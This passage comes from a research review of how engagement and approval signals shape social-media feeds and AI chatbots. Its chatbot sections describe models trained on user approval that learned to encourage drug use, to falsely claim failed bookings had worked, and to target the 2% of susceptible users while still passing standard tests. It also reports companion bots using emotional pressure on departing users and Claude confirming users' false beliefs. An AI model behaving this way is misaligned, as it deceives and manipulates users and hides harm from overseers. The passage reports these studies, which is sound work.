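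For political posts, these answers weaken the defence that a ranked feed serves tastes users have no setting to express. If users had wanted angrier politics than the accounts they follow supply, they should have said yes to more of the political posts in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, but they said yes to fewer. The defence holds up better for other posts, which were at least as welcome in the ranked feed as in the chronological one. About 30% of the feeds contained no political posts, and the audit gives little sign that ranking made those feeds worse for users.

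Chronological order is also biased, towards accounts that post constantly. According to the supplement by Milli and colleagues, the news agency Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological feeds and 14 times in the ranked ones. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, appeared 151 times in the chronological feeds and 1,387 times in the ranked ones. During the study, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had artificially boosted Musk's posts, which Musk denied. If the report was right, some of the difference between the feeds came from a decision about one account rather than from ranking by engagement.

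The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey, and more of them were Democrats (56%, compared with 43%). Everyone used a desktop browser, so the study missed what people see and do differently on a phone. It also covered only the top ten posts, while Milli and colleagues cite a finding that people view about 30 in a session.

A one-time comparison of ranked and chronological feeds may understate the influence of ranking, because ranking also affects the chronological feed. People follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and authors learn to write posts that rank well. On the other hand, the worse feelings readers have about their opponents just after reading a post may not last, and only experiments that change people's feeds for weeks can show whether they do.

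### Building a feed from users' answers

Milli and colleagues also tested an alternative ranking. They took the roughly twenty posts each participant had rated, scored each one 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and kept the ten with the highest scores. One version broke ties at random, and a second broke them in favour of posts without hostility to the other side. The table compares both versions and Twitter's ranking with the chronological feed.

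| Difference from the chronological feed, in SD | Twitter's ranking | Users' answers, random ties | Users' answers, ties against hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

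Ranking by users' answers removed most of the extra anger and hostility. Almost all of the reduction came from dropping posts by users' political opponents and posts that attacked users' own side. Posts attacking users' opponents remained about as common as before. A feed like this would drop the post calling teachers lazy from Ruth's feed but keep the ones that mock the party she votes against. She might be happier with it but hear less from people who disagree with her.

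The version that broke ties against hostility avoided this tilt, and participants wanted its posts just as much. Tie-breaking could make such a difference because participants said yes to nearly two-thirds of the posts. Many participants must therefore have had more than ten posts tied for the top score, which left room to exclude hostile posts without including unwanted ones.

Both versions are simulations that Milli and colleagues had not planned in advance. They used each participant's real answers, whereas a platform would have to predict answers for millions of posts from the few that users rate. The small pool of posts could also have exaggerated the tilt towards views participants agreed with, because the ranking had already picked about half of the posts for engagement. Participants might have welcomed civil posts from the other side if there had been more of them.

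Evidence from Facebook, however, suggests that asking people what they want makes a feed less one-sided. Agan, Davenport and colleagues argue in *Automating Automaticity* (2023) that people's biases are strongest when they choose quickly and without thinking, so an algorithm that learns from quick choices will copy those biases. According to Milli and colleagues' summary of the results, ranking by engagement showed people more content from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did.

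Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be more deliberate than these other loyalties. Someone who notices they have been scrolling past people of another religion may be ashamed of it, but few people are ashamed of preferring their own party. If so, asking users what they want can correct biases they would reject, but will leave in place or even strengthen the ones they endorse.

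### Comparing a feed with users' values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, took a less direct approach. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They measured participants' values using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme of 19 values, including caring, tradition, achievement and the protection of nature. A browser extension then collected posts from each participant's "For You" feed and "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts they follow.

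A language model trained on human judgements scored how strongly each post expressed each value. The researchers estimated how the values in a post from an account the user followed related to its chance of being promoted into the "For You" feed. Posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe were the most likely to be promoted. The ranking demoted posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature.

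The researchers used rank correlations to compare these results with what participants valued. A correlation of 1 would mean that the feed favoured values in the same order as the user, −1 the reverse order, and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. The posts available from followed accounts matched users' values fairly well (0.30), so people were not following accounts that clashed with their values. When the algorithm ranked those posts, the values it favoured correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15).

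| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| What the ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| The same, in a replication | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| What users thought it promoted | +0.03 | +0.16 |
| What they liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| What they reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| What they replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

A correlation of −0.15 is weak. It means that what the feed shows is mostly unrelated to a person's values and leans slightly against them. The difference between the parties appeared in both the main study and the replication, but its size is easy to overstate. Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, a popular account of the research, reports that the promoted content is more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. That ratio means little because the Republican figure is so close to zero,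 and in the replication it had the opposite sign.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but their replies matched their values much less well, and Democrats' replies leaned slightly towards posts that went against their values. Twitter's 2023 weights counted a reply 27 times as much as a like, so replying to offensive posts could bring a user more of them and lead to further replies.

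Likes and reposts made up 93% of the engagement recorded in the study, and the correlations suggest that people gave them more often to posts they liked than to posts they disagreed with. Some summaries of the study don't distinguish replies from other reactions. For example, according to Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, people react more often to posts they disagree with than to posts they like.

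The evidence about replies is limited. The team could analyse 961 reactions from 149 people, and if 6.8% of those were replies, the finding rests on about 65 replies. The study was also observational, and Epstein and colleagues call for a causal test. Promoting popular posts to everyone could explain the party difference. The posts that attracted the most engagement across X matched Republicans' values better than Democrats', so a system that promoted them would clash more with Democrats' values even if it learned nothing from Democrats' replies.

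Milli and colleagues' data from the previous year show a similar imbalance. For left-leaning users, right-leaning posts made up 8% of political posts in the chronological feed and 16% in the ranked one. For right-leaning users, left-leaning posts made up 21% in both feeds.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has supported the reply explanation. He wrote that the model predicting replies had been the largest cause of users seeing "ragebait", meaning posts designed to provoke anger, as 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports. According to Bier, X had recently multiplied the weight of predicted replies to friends' posts by 15, and this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If Bier is right, X has changed the feed since the 2024 measurements, and it may now clash less with users' values, though confirming this would take a new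 audit.

### When a clash of values means an unwanted post

A post that clashes with someone's values may still be one they want to see. Someone who cares most about kindness might open X for cricket scores and jokes. They might also want to read about a law they oppose, or keep track of what people say about teachers. A survey of their values is therefore not enough to determine what they want to see in their feed.

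The measured clash also depends on how accurately people describe their values. If people exaggerate how much they care about others, a feed that demotes posts about caring will seem to conflict with their values more than it does.

Milli and colleagues measured what users want more directly by asking about each post, and their participants wanted 65% of what the ranked feed showed them. The two audits took place in different years with different people, so their results can't be combined directly, but they don't contradict each other. A feed can lean slightly against someone's values and still consist mainly of posts they are happy to see. Asking the same people about both their values and individual posts would show how often they don't want the posts that clash with their values.

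But a "yes" may also overstate how well the feed serves the user. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) compares recommendations based on what people actually want with recommendations based on what they would ideally want. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. One of the paper's examples is a reader who is tempted by a sensational opinion piece but would ideally read even-handed reporting. She might well say yes to the opinion piece in a survey like Milli and colleagues', since they asked what people wanted to be shown, not what they would ideally want.

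A values survey may therefore detect a problem that a question about each post misses. But on its own it can't show whether a feed is disappointing people or giving them a break from their principles. Milli and colleagues' results are better evidence for the narrower claim that ranking shows people posts they don't want, but they support it mainly for political posts.

### Ranking by chosen values

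If users want a feed that fits their values, software can already build one. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, had the language model GPT-4o score posts from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's 19 values. Users give each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the software ranks posts by

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

where each v is the post's score on a value and each w is the user's weight. The sum has the same form as the one behind X's feed, with values in place of predicted reactions. If Ruth gives caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5, a post that scores 4 on caring and 2 on wealth gets 4 − 1 = 3. A post about a fundraising dinner could outrank a plain account of someone nursing a parent if it scored high enough on caring to make up for the money.

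GPT-4o's scores differed from the consensus of several human raters by 0.95 points on average. Individual raters differed from the consensus of the others by 1.07, so the model did about as well as a person. But a post scores 0 for caring whether it is unrelated to caring or cruel, so increasing the weight on caring brings kind posts to the top without pushing cruel ones below neutral ones.

In the first experiment, 141 users of X filled in a values questionnaire and then saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they had rated highly. When asked which feed contained more of that value, they were right in 76% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 100% for protecting nature and 90% for caring, but only 47% for avoiding upsetting others. Values such as novelty and independence were also harder to spot, perhaps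 because X's ranking already favours posts that express them.

In a second experiment, 250 participants set the weights themselves with sliders. The more values they adjusted, the harder the resulting feed was to recognise, although this effect levelled off. The order of posts in the new feeds was almost unrelated to X's (a rank correlation of 0.06). The two rankings placed any given pair of posts in the same order only about 53% of the time.

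These experiments show that people can see what the sliders do, but a user could correctly identify the feed with more humility in it and still choose the other one. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that what people want in a feed may differ from their personal values, which is one reason they gave users sliders. The sliders also carry the same risk as ranking political content by stated preference. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds containing only a person's own values would be a "very scary and dark reality", but guessed that many people would choose some variety if they stopped to think about it.

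### Telling TikTok to stop

Many apps let users mark a video as "Not Interested". In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works on TikTok. They ran automated accounts on simulated Android phones so that they could study the mobile app, whereas earlier audits had used the website. They also found a way to copy one account's viewing history to new accounts, so that accounts could start with the same history and then behave differently.

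The accounts first signalled an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting by searching for the topic and watching 25 videos. They then went through 200 videos in the main feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. TikTok adapted quickly. Cooking made up 44.5% of the videos shown to an account that watched it, compared with 8.5% for one that skipped everything. For betting, the figures were 44.5% and 1.5%.

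Next, the researchers copied these accounts and used the copies to simulate users losing interest in a topic. In a test on cooking, cooking made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for accounts that kept watching it. The share was 16% for accounts that skipped cooking videos after a second or two, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested", no more than for accounts with no history of watching cooking. In 15 further runs across the three topics, the button worked significantly better than skipping in 10, and there was no significant difference in the other five.

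TikTok does respond to signs of disinterest, sometimes strongly. This result is more favourable than many users' reports suggest, since some say the button does nothing. Kaplan and colleagues point out that both can be true, because a measurable reduction may still fall short of what people expect when they ask a company to stop showing them something. The automated accounts were also more persistent than most people, marking every video they detected on the topic. Real users first have to find the button, which is in the "Share" menu or appears after a long press on the video.

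The effect was also easy to undo. In the last stage, some accounts stopped objecting and went back to watching videos on the topic. Eleven of the 15 that had only skipped these videos soon got significantly more of them than accounts that kept skipping, as did 5 of the 15 that had used the button.

Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, but an account that starts watching cooking videos again might belong to someone who wants to cook, in which case TikTok would be right to bring the videos back. For someone trying to give up gambling, a few minutes of weakness could bring back the betting videos they had asked TikTok to remove. Watching looks the same in both cases, so a system that lets recent watching override an earlier request will help the first person but harm the second. Betting videos came back in 3 of 10 runs and cooking videos in 7 of 10, but the study doesn't establish why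 the rates differed.

YouTube has faced similar complaints. Kaplan and colleagues cite a 2019 article from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, among evidence that platforms have made it hard for people to correct what a system has inferred about them. Automated accounts can show what a control does under fixed conditions, but not how it works for people who also like, share and comment, and who find new interests as they drop old ones. The TikTok accounts had nothing else to watch, whereas a real user who turned from betting to gardening would give the system a new topic to recommend, which might make the old one fade faster.

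## What assistants learn from user approval, and what their conversation logs show

An assistant writes its own answers, whereas a feed reorders other people's posts, so rewarding an assistant for winning approval during training can change what its answers say. To find out how, researchers have trained models on approval and compared the results, and have searched logs of real conversations for answers that please users but don't serve their interests.

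### Do people prefer agreeable answers?

Much of the concern about human ratings goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), a paper led by Mrinank Sharma. In one test, the researchers took misconceptions that a user might hold and used Claude 2's preference model to score two answers to each, one that agreed with the misconception and one that was plainly truthful. The sycophantic answer scored higher 95% of the time.

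In a related test, crowd-workers mostly preferred helpful, truthful answers to sycophantic ones, though less reliably on harder questions. This doesn't show that people favor sycophancy less than the model does, because the first test used plainer truthful answers. The crowd-workers also didn't hold the mistaken beliefs, and a user who did might have been less glad to be corrected.

Newer work suggests that the bias in human ratings is small and often harmless. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between answers. HH-RLHF, from Claude's developer Anthropic, records which answers crowd-workers chose as more helpful. Chatbot Arena collects votes from visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment has annotators in five countries. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with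 the user and judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement, since agreeing with a correct claim isn't sycophancy.

| Compared with the rejected answer, the preferred one was | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. The preference was often strongest when the user was right. But when users made unsound claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. So the bias depends on who rates the answers and what the company asks them to judge.

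A weak preference for agreeable answers could still have a strong effect on training. In the preference-model formula, an answer with a 59% chance of being preferred leads by only 0.36 points. With that lead, if two answers are otherwise equally good, the agreeable one ranks first every time, not just 59% of the time. Other differences between answers will often outweigh such a small lead, so the effect should be largest where raters can't tell which answer is better.

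Sycophancy also has sources other than ratings. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a user's profile directly before a question, 14 models became, on average, 7 percentage points more likely to agree when they shouldn't have. A company that collected perfect ratings could therefore still make its assistant more sycophantic by giving it a memory of the user.

### Training on thumbs-up from simulated users

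Companies can also train on feedback from users, which costs nothing to collect, instead of paying raters. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the possible effects in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, then repeated the process with new conversations.

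| Setting | What tended to earn approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the fault | Say the booking had worked, or put the user off booking |
| Advice on a risky first, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the risks |
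| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful answers appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy setting, many people would rather hear a hard truth than be encouraged, so Williams and colleagues also ran versions in which only some users rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. It could distinguish the groups by cues in the text, and treating them differently earned more approval than any single way of answering. The result held even when the text didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

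Harm aimed at so few people is hard to detect. The model trained with 2% of users susceptible scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

The fixes the researchers tried often failed. Mixing in safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful advice but improved scores on the standard tests, which could have given a developer false confidence. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. This filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had worked, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

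The users were simulated, and the researchers had set them up to reward bad answers. The researchers also call the setting with risky firsts unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if susceptible users exist, but not how many exist or how often they would reward such answers.

### Training on hearts from real users

Meta has since tried something similar on real users of its Meta AI chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a model to predict which messages would get a heart reaction, and used its predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Meta chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week.

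| Version of the chatbot | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight on hearts | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate weight | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Heavy weight | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. The version that weighted hearts most heavily sometimes wrote goodbye in message after message, for example when a user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts were also more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

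This is a milder failure than encouraging drug use. The rewards for helpfulness and safety may have prevented a worse one, although safety scores also fell somewhat. The model that predicted hearts gave low scores to justified refusals and was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so its scores alone would have been a poor basis for training. The averages in the table can't rule out the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, since harm to one user in fifty would barely change them.

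Hearts are also rare. About one message in a thousand got one, and the 28% increase raised that to about 1.3 in a thousand. So the reactions of a very small and unusual group of users, or of users in an unusual mood, changed the chatbot's tone for everyone who used that version.

### Tuning companions for longer conversations

Companion apps, which offer AI friends, partners and fictional characters, have optimized for engagement more directly. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on one such app, Chai. The chatbot itself stayed the same. It produced several possible replies to each message, usually four, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most engaging. This made conversations up to 70% longer.

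In a 30-day test on new users, the researchers compared three versions of the second model with a chatbot that had none.

| What the second model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Predicting whether the user would keep talking produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in return visits. The two-selves model would explain this, since the reflective self decides whether to open the app again. Return visits should therefore be a better guide than conversation length to what people value, though people may also come back out of habit or loneliness.

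Data from Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, fit this pattern. According to *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), users with the longest conversations had fewer conversations than other users. This is only a correlation, and people who wanted one long chat may have had no reason to return.

Meta has since applied a more elaborate method to the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model. Trained annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and Meta also used predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. In seven-day randomised tests, the best versions raised by 8.8% the average share of the week's periods in which people used the characters. Among people who used the characters at all, they raised the amount of use by 19.4%.

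The company's own preference model favoured one version's replies over the previous version's in 71% of comparisons on user conversations, well above the usual 50–65%, but real users used the new version slightly less. Training had produced replies that scored well without increasing engagement, the company's own goal. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. This helps catch faulty predictions of engagement, but it doesn't protect users if engagement is the wrong goal.

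More engaging companion chatbots aren't necessarily habit-forming. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to a daily chatbot conversation or daily word games. After the study ended, 22% of the chatbot group carried on, compared with 62% of the word-game group. The chatbot group was told to use a chatbot, though, and people who seek one out may get more attached.

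### What 1.5 million Claude conversations contained

Training experiments show how approval can change a model, but not how often people receive harmful answers in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues looked for such answers in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025, focusing on three ways an assistant could distort a user's thinking or actions. To protect privacy, language models read and classified the conversations and summarized groups of similar ones.

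- *Reality distortion* means leading someone towards false beliefs. Some users suspected that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them. Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches as proof.
- *Value judgement distortion* can occur when someone hands their moral judgement to the assistant. In conversations about relationships, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them.
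- *Action distortion* can occur when someone hands over decisions or actions that ought to express their own values. Claude wrote romantic messages word for word, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending them.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two kinds each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Claude inventing things outright played a small part in reality distortion. More often, users asked Claude to confirm a belief they already held, Claude did, and they built on the answer.

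The rate depended heavily on the topic. Counting both moderate and severe cases, the researchers flagged about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. They flagged less than 1% of conversations on software development, which made up about 40% of use. The average across all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who mainly asks about relationships.

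All of these figures measure potential harm, since a user could read "CONFIRMED" and dismiss it. The researchers also looked for signs that distortions had affected users' beliefs or actions, such as someone confronting a supposed conspirator or regretting a message Claude had drafted. They found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken regretted or otherwise misaligned actions in 0.018%. Both rates probably miss many cases, because people who regret following advice may never tell the assistant, and people who still believe something false have no reason to regret acting on it.

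The classifier is another source of error. It came within one level of human raters' judgement more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). Small error rates can also distort estimates of rare events. If the classifier wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe reality distortion, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the reported cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

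### The rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps most conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied changes over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The share that the researchers flagged rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The new models alone probably don't explain the sharp rise, although Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out shortly before it. A change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump, but the increase continued gradually over several months. People had also started to bring more personal problems to Claude, but that can't fully explain the rise either, because the flagged share rose within the riskiest topics too.

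Users may have become more willing to confide in an assistant, or more vulnerable people may have started rating conversations. The increase could also be a side effect of better models. If fewer people complained about broken code, conversations about personal problems would make up more of the rated sample without becoming more common. The data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Why users approved of flagged conversations

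For all three kinds of distortion, users gave a thumbs-up to a larger share of the flagged conversations than of rated conversations in general. A company that trained on these ratings without correction would reward the behaviour that the researchers consider risky.

Differences between topics don't explain this, because Sharma and colleagues found a consistent pattern across topics. Topic could have mattered if, for example, people gave a thumbs-down mostly when code failed, which would lower the overall average and make emotional conversations look good by comparison.

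Users gave far fewer thumbs-up than average in conversations where they showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted a moral judgement that wasn't theirs. That is partly a result of how this was measured, since regret was one of the signs the researchers looked for. But conversations in which users had come to believe something false still got above-average approval, presumably because the users didn't know it was false. A company that waited for later ratings might therefore catch bad advice that people regretted, but it would still miss false beliefs that made them happy.

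It is less clear that users preferred the distortion itself. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows what the same person would have thought of a more cautious answer. A lonely user might have given a thumbs-up for an hour of patient attention despite one piece of flattery. Ratings also come only from people who choose to give them, who may be unusually grateful or annoyed.

Some users may also have good reasons to defer. Suppose Ruth, the schoolteacher, dislikes writing awkward messages. She regularly asks an assistant to turn down invitations for her, sends its drafts unchanged and gives them a thumbs-up. A classifier might flag her conversations for action distortion because she has handed over something personal and accepted the result. But she may have sensibly decided that she would rather spend the time marking, in which case her approval would be a good guide to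 her interests. A count of thumbs-up can't distinguish her approval from that of the man who gives a thumbs-up when an assistant confirms his belief that his neighbours are spying on him.

### Testing a preference model

Companies don't usually train on raw thumbs-up ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. If that model favoured the flagged behaviour, as users did, any assistant trained with it would learn that behaviour.

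The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that might invite a disempowering answer, for example because the user asks what to do or wants a claim confirmed. They kept the 360 that most often drew such answers from a model instructed to give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 new answers to each, and Opus classified every answer as disempowering or not.

The researchers then used the preference model to select the answer it rated highest from increasingly large sets of these answers. The larger the set, the more strongly the model's ratings affect the result. Suppose half of all answers are disempowering. A model that always avoided them would select one only when every answer in the set was disempowering, which would happen 25% of the time with two answers and 3% with five. A model whose ratings were unrelated to disempowerment would select one 50% of the time, whatever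 the size of the set.

Anthropic's preference model behaved much more like the one that ignored disempowerment. Giving it more answers to choose from changed little about how often it chose disempowering ones. This is better than the thumbs-up data would suggest, since a model that matched users' apparent preferences should have chosen them more often. But training an assistant with Anthropic's model would leave any existing tendency to disempower users largely unchanged. For example, an assistant that was already too willing to tell people whether to leave their partners would probably stay that way unless its developers rewarded something else.

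Because the researchers chose prompts that were likely to cause trouble, the result doesn't show how the preference model behaves on typical questions. The classification of answers is also debatable. If a user asked for a moral verdict, a direct answer could count as disempowering, while a refusal or an invitation to consider their own values would not. A user who wanted a frank opinion might reasonably find those alternatives evasive. Opus sometimes classified answers with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase like "but you know best". A preference model that gave such phrases no weight would appear in this test to have no preference between disempowering answers and others, even if the phrases deserved no weight.

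### When users say goodbye to a companion

Makers of companion apps have a stronger incentive to retain users than makers of an assistant used mostly for coding. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye, using 200 short conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user for four messages and then sent a prewritten goodbye, although the abstract describes "real farewells". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving.

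On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to a user who was leaving tried to keep them from going. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the chatbot said it was hurt or, in role-play, physically stopped the user from going. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes itself as a wellness companion, produced no such replies.

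The audit doesn't establish that the companies trained their chatbots to do this. Users created many of the characters on these apps, and a character in a romance may cling to the user because that is typical of the genre. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, even though it had published a method for rewarding replies that keep people talking. Meta's chatbot, which was trained on heart reactions, had the opposite fault and said goodbye too often. How an app behaves at the end of a conversation may therefore depend on which signal its owner rewards and on what its characters are supposed to be like.

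De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and people could then leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read similar exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
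|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in role-play) | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer first | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral farewell, but enjoyment didn't explain the extra time. Curiosity explained much of the effect of hinting that there was more to say, while anger led people to send more messages after the other tactics. Researchers read a sample of 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, and one offered to come back after eight that evening, but all of these messages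 would look like interest in an engagement log.

These were short conversations with a companion that people had just met, so the results may not apply to someone who has talked to the same character for months. The extra time was also under two minutes on average. But hinting at one more thing to say, the tactic that kept people longest, didn't increase their intention to quit, so a company that tracked only departing users would have no reason to remove it. Grabbing someone's arm did make them want to quit, which gives companies a reason to stop it.

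## Field experiments that change the feed

An audit can show that a feed contains posts people don't want, but not whether they would be better off with a different feed. To find that out, researchers have changed people's feeds in randomised trials. The changes have affected how long people spend on a platform and how angry they feel while scrolling. Researchers also measured wellbeing in two of the largest experiments and found no effect in either.

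### Switching the ranking off and on

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to replace the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with roughly chronological ones. Guess and colleagues published the results in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) reports that the change cut time spent by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. People also saw substantially different political content, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes.

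The drop in time spent on the chronological feed shows that ranking holds people's attention, but it doesn't tell us whether they lost anything by leaving sooner. Ruth might spend less time on a chronological feed because it no longer shows her insults, or because a news agency's hourly posts bury her friend's photographs.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also asked people how satisfied they were with their lives. X already let users choose between its ranked feed and a chronological one, so the researchers didn't need its cooperation. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76% had been using the ranked feed before the experiment. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm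 on and of switching it off.

| Compared with people who kept their old feed | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 1,206 | 3,759 |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Share using X at least as much as before | 82.1% against 76.8% | 78.9% against 80.5% (not significant) |
| Wellbeing | No significant effect | No significant effect |

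Switching the algorithm on also moved some political opinions to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this is because the ranked feed led users to follow new accounts, particularly those of conservative activists, which they kept following after returning to chronological order. If so, the algorithm still influences what people see when they switch to a chronological feed after years of ranking, and experiments that only switch ranking off, like the one at Meta, will understate its effects.

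The same explanation might apply to engagement, but the evidence for an asymmetry there is weak. The two effects differ in size by 0.08 SD, which could easily be chance given their margins of error. Also, people who had already chosen a chronological feed may react to ranking differently from those who had kept X's default ranked feed.

The experiment could also have missed a wellbeing effect of 0.1 SD among people who switched the algorithm on, if that estimate was about as precise as the one for their engagement. About 15% of participants said they hadn't kept to their assigned feed most of the time, which would make any effect look smaller. Still, people used X more without reporting better or worse lives, so the extra engagement is poor evidence that the ranked feed did them good.

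### Five feeds designed to be better

Unlike a chronological feed, the five rankings tested in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) were meant to do some good, mainly by reducing hostility between Democrats and Republicans. Three came from a competition among research teams, and the organisers chose the other two.

The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and included 9,386 American adults. Each installed a browser extension that intercepted the first few dozen posts on Facebook, X or Reddit before they appeared. The extension sent the text to the researchers' server, which reordered, removed or added posts and returned the new list. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged. The server made everyone wait the same half-second, so that slower loading couldn't explain any difference between the groups.

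The table shows each ranking's effect compared with the control group. Effects on the experience index and wellbeing are in standard deviations, effects on time are in minutes a day, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| Ranking | What it did | Experience index | Wellbeing | Time on Facebook | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
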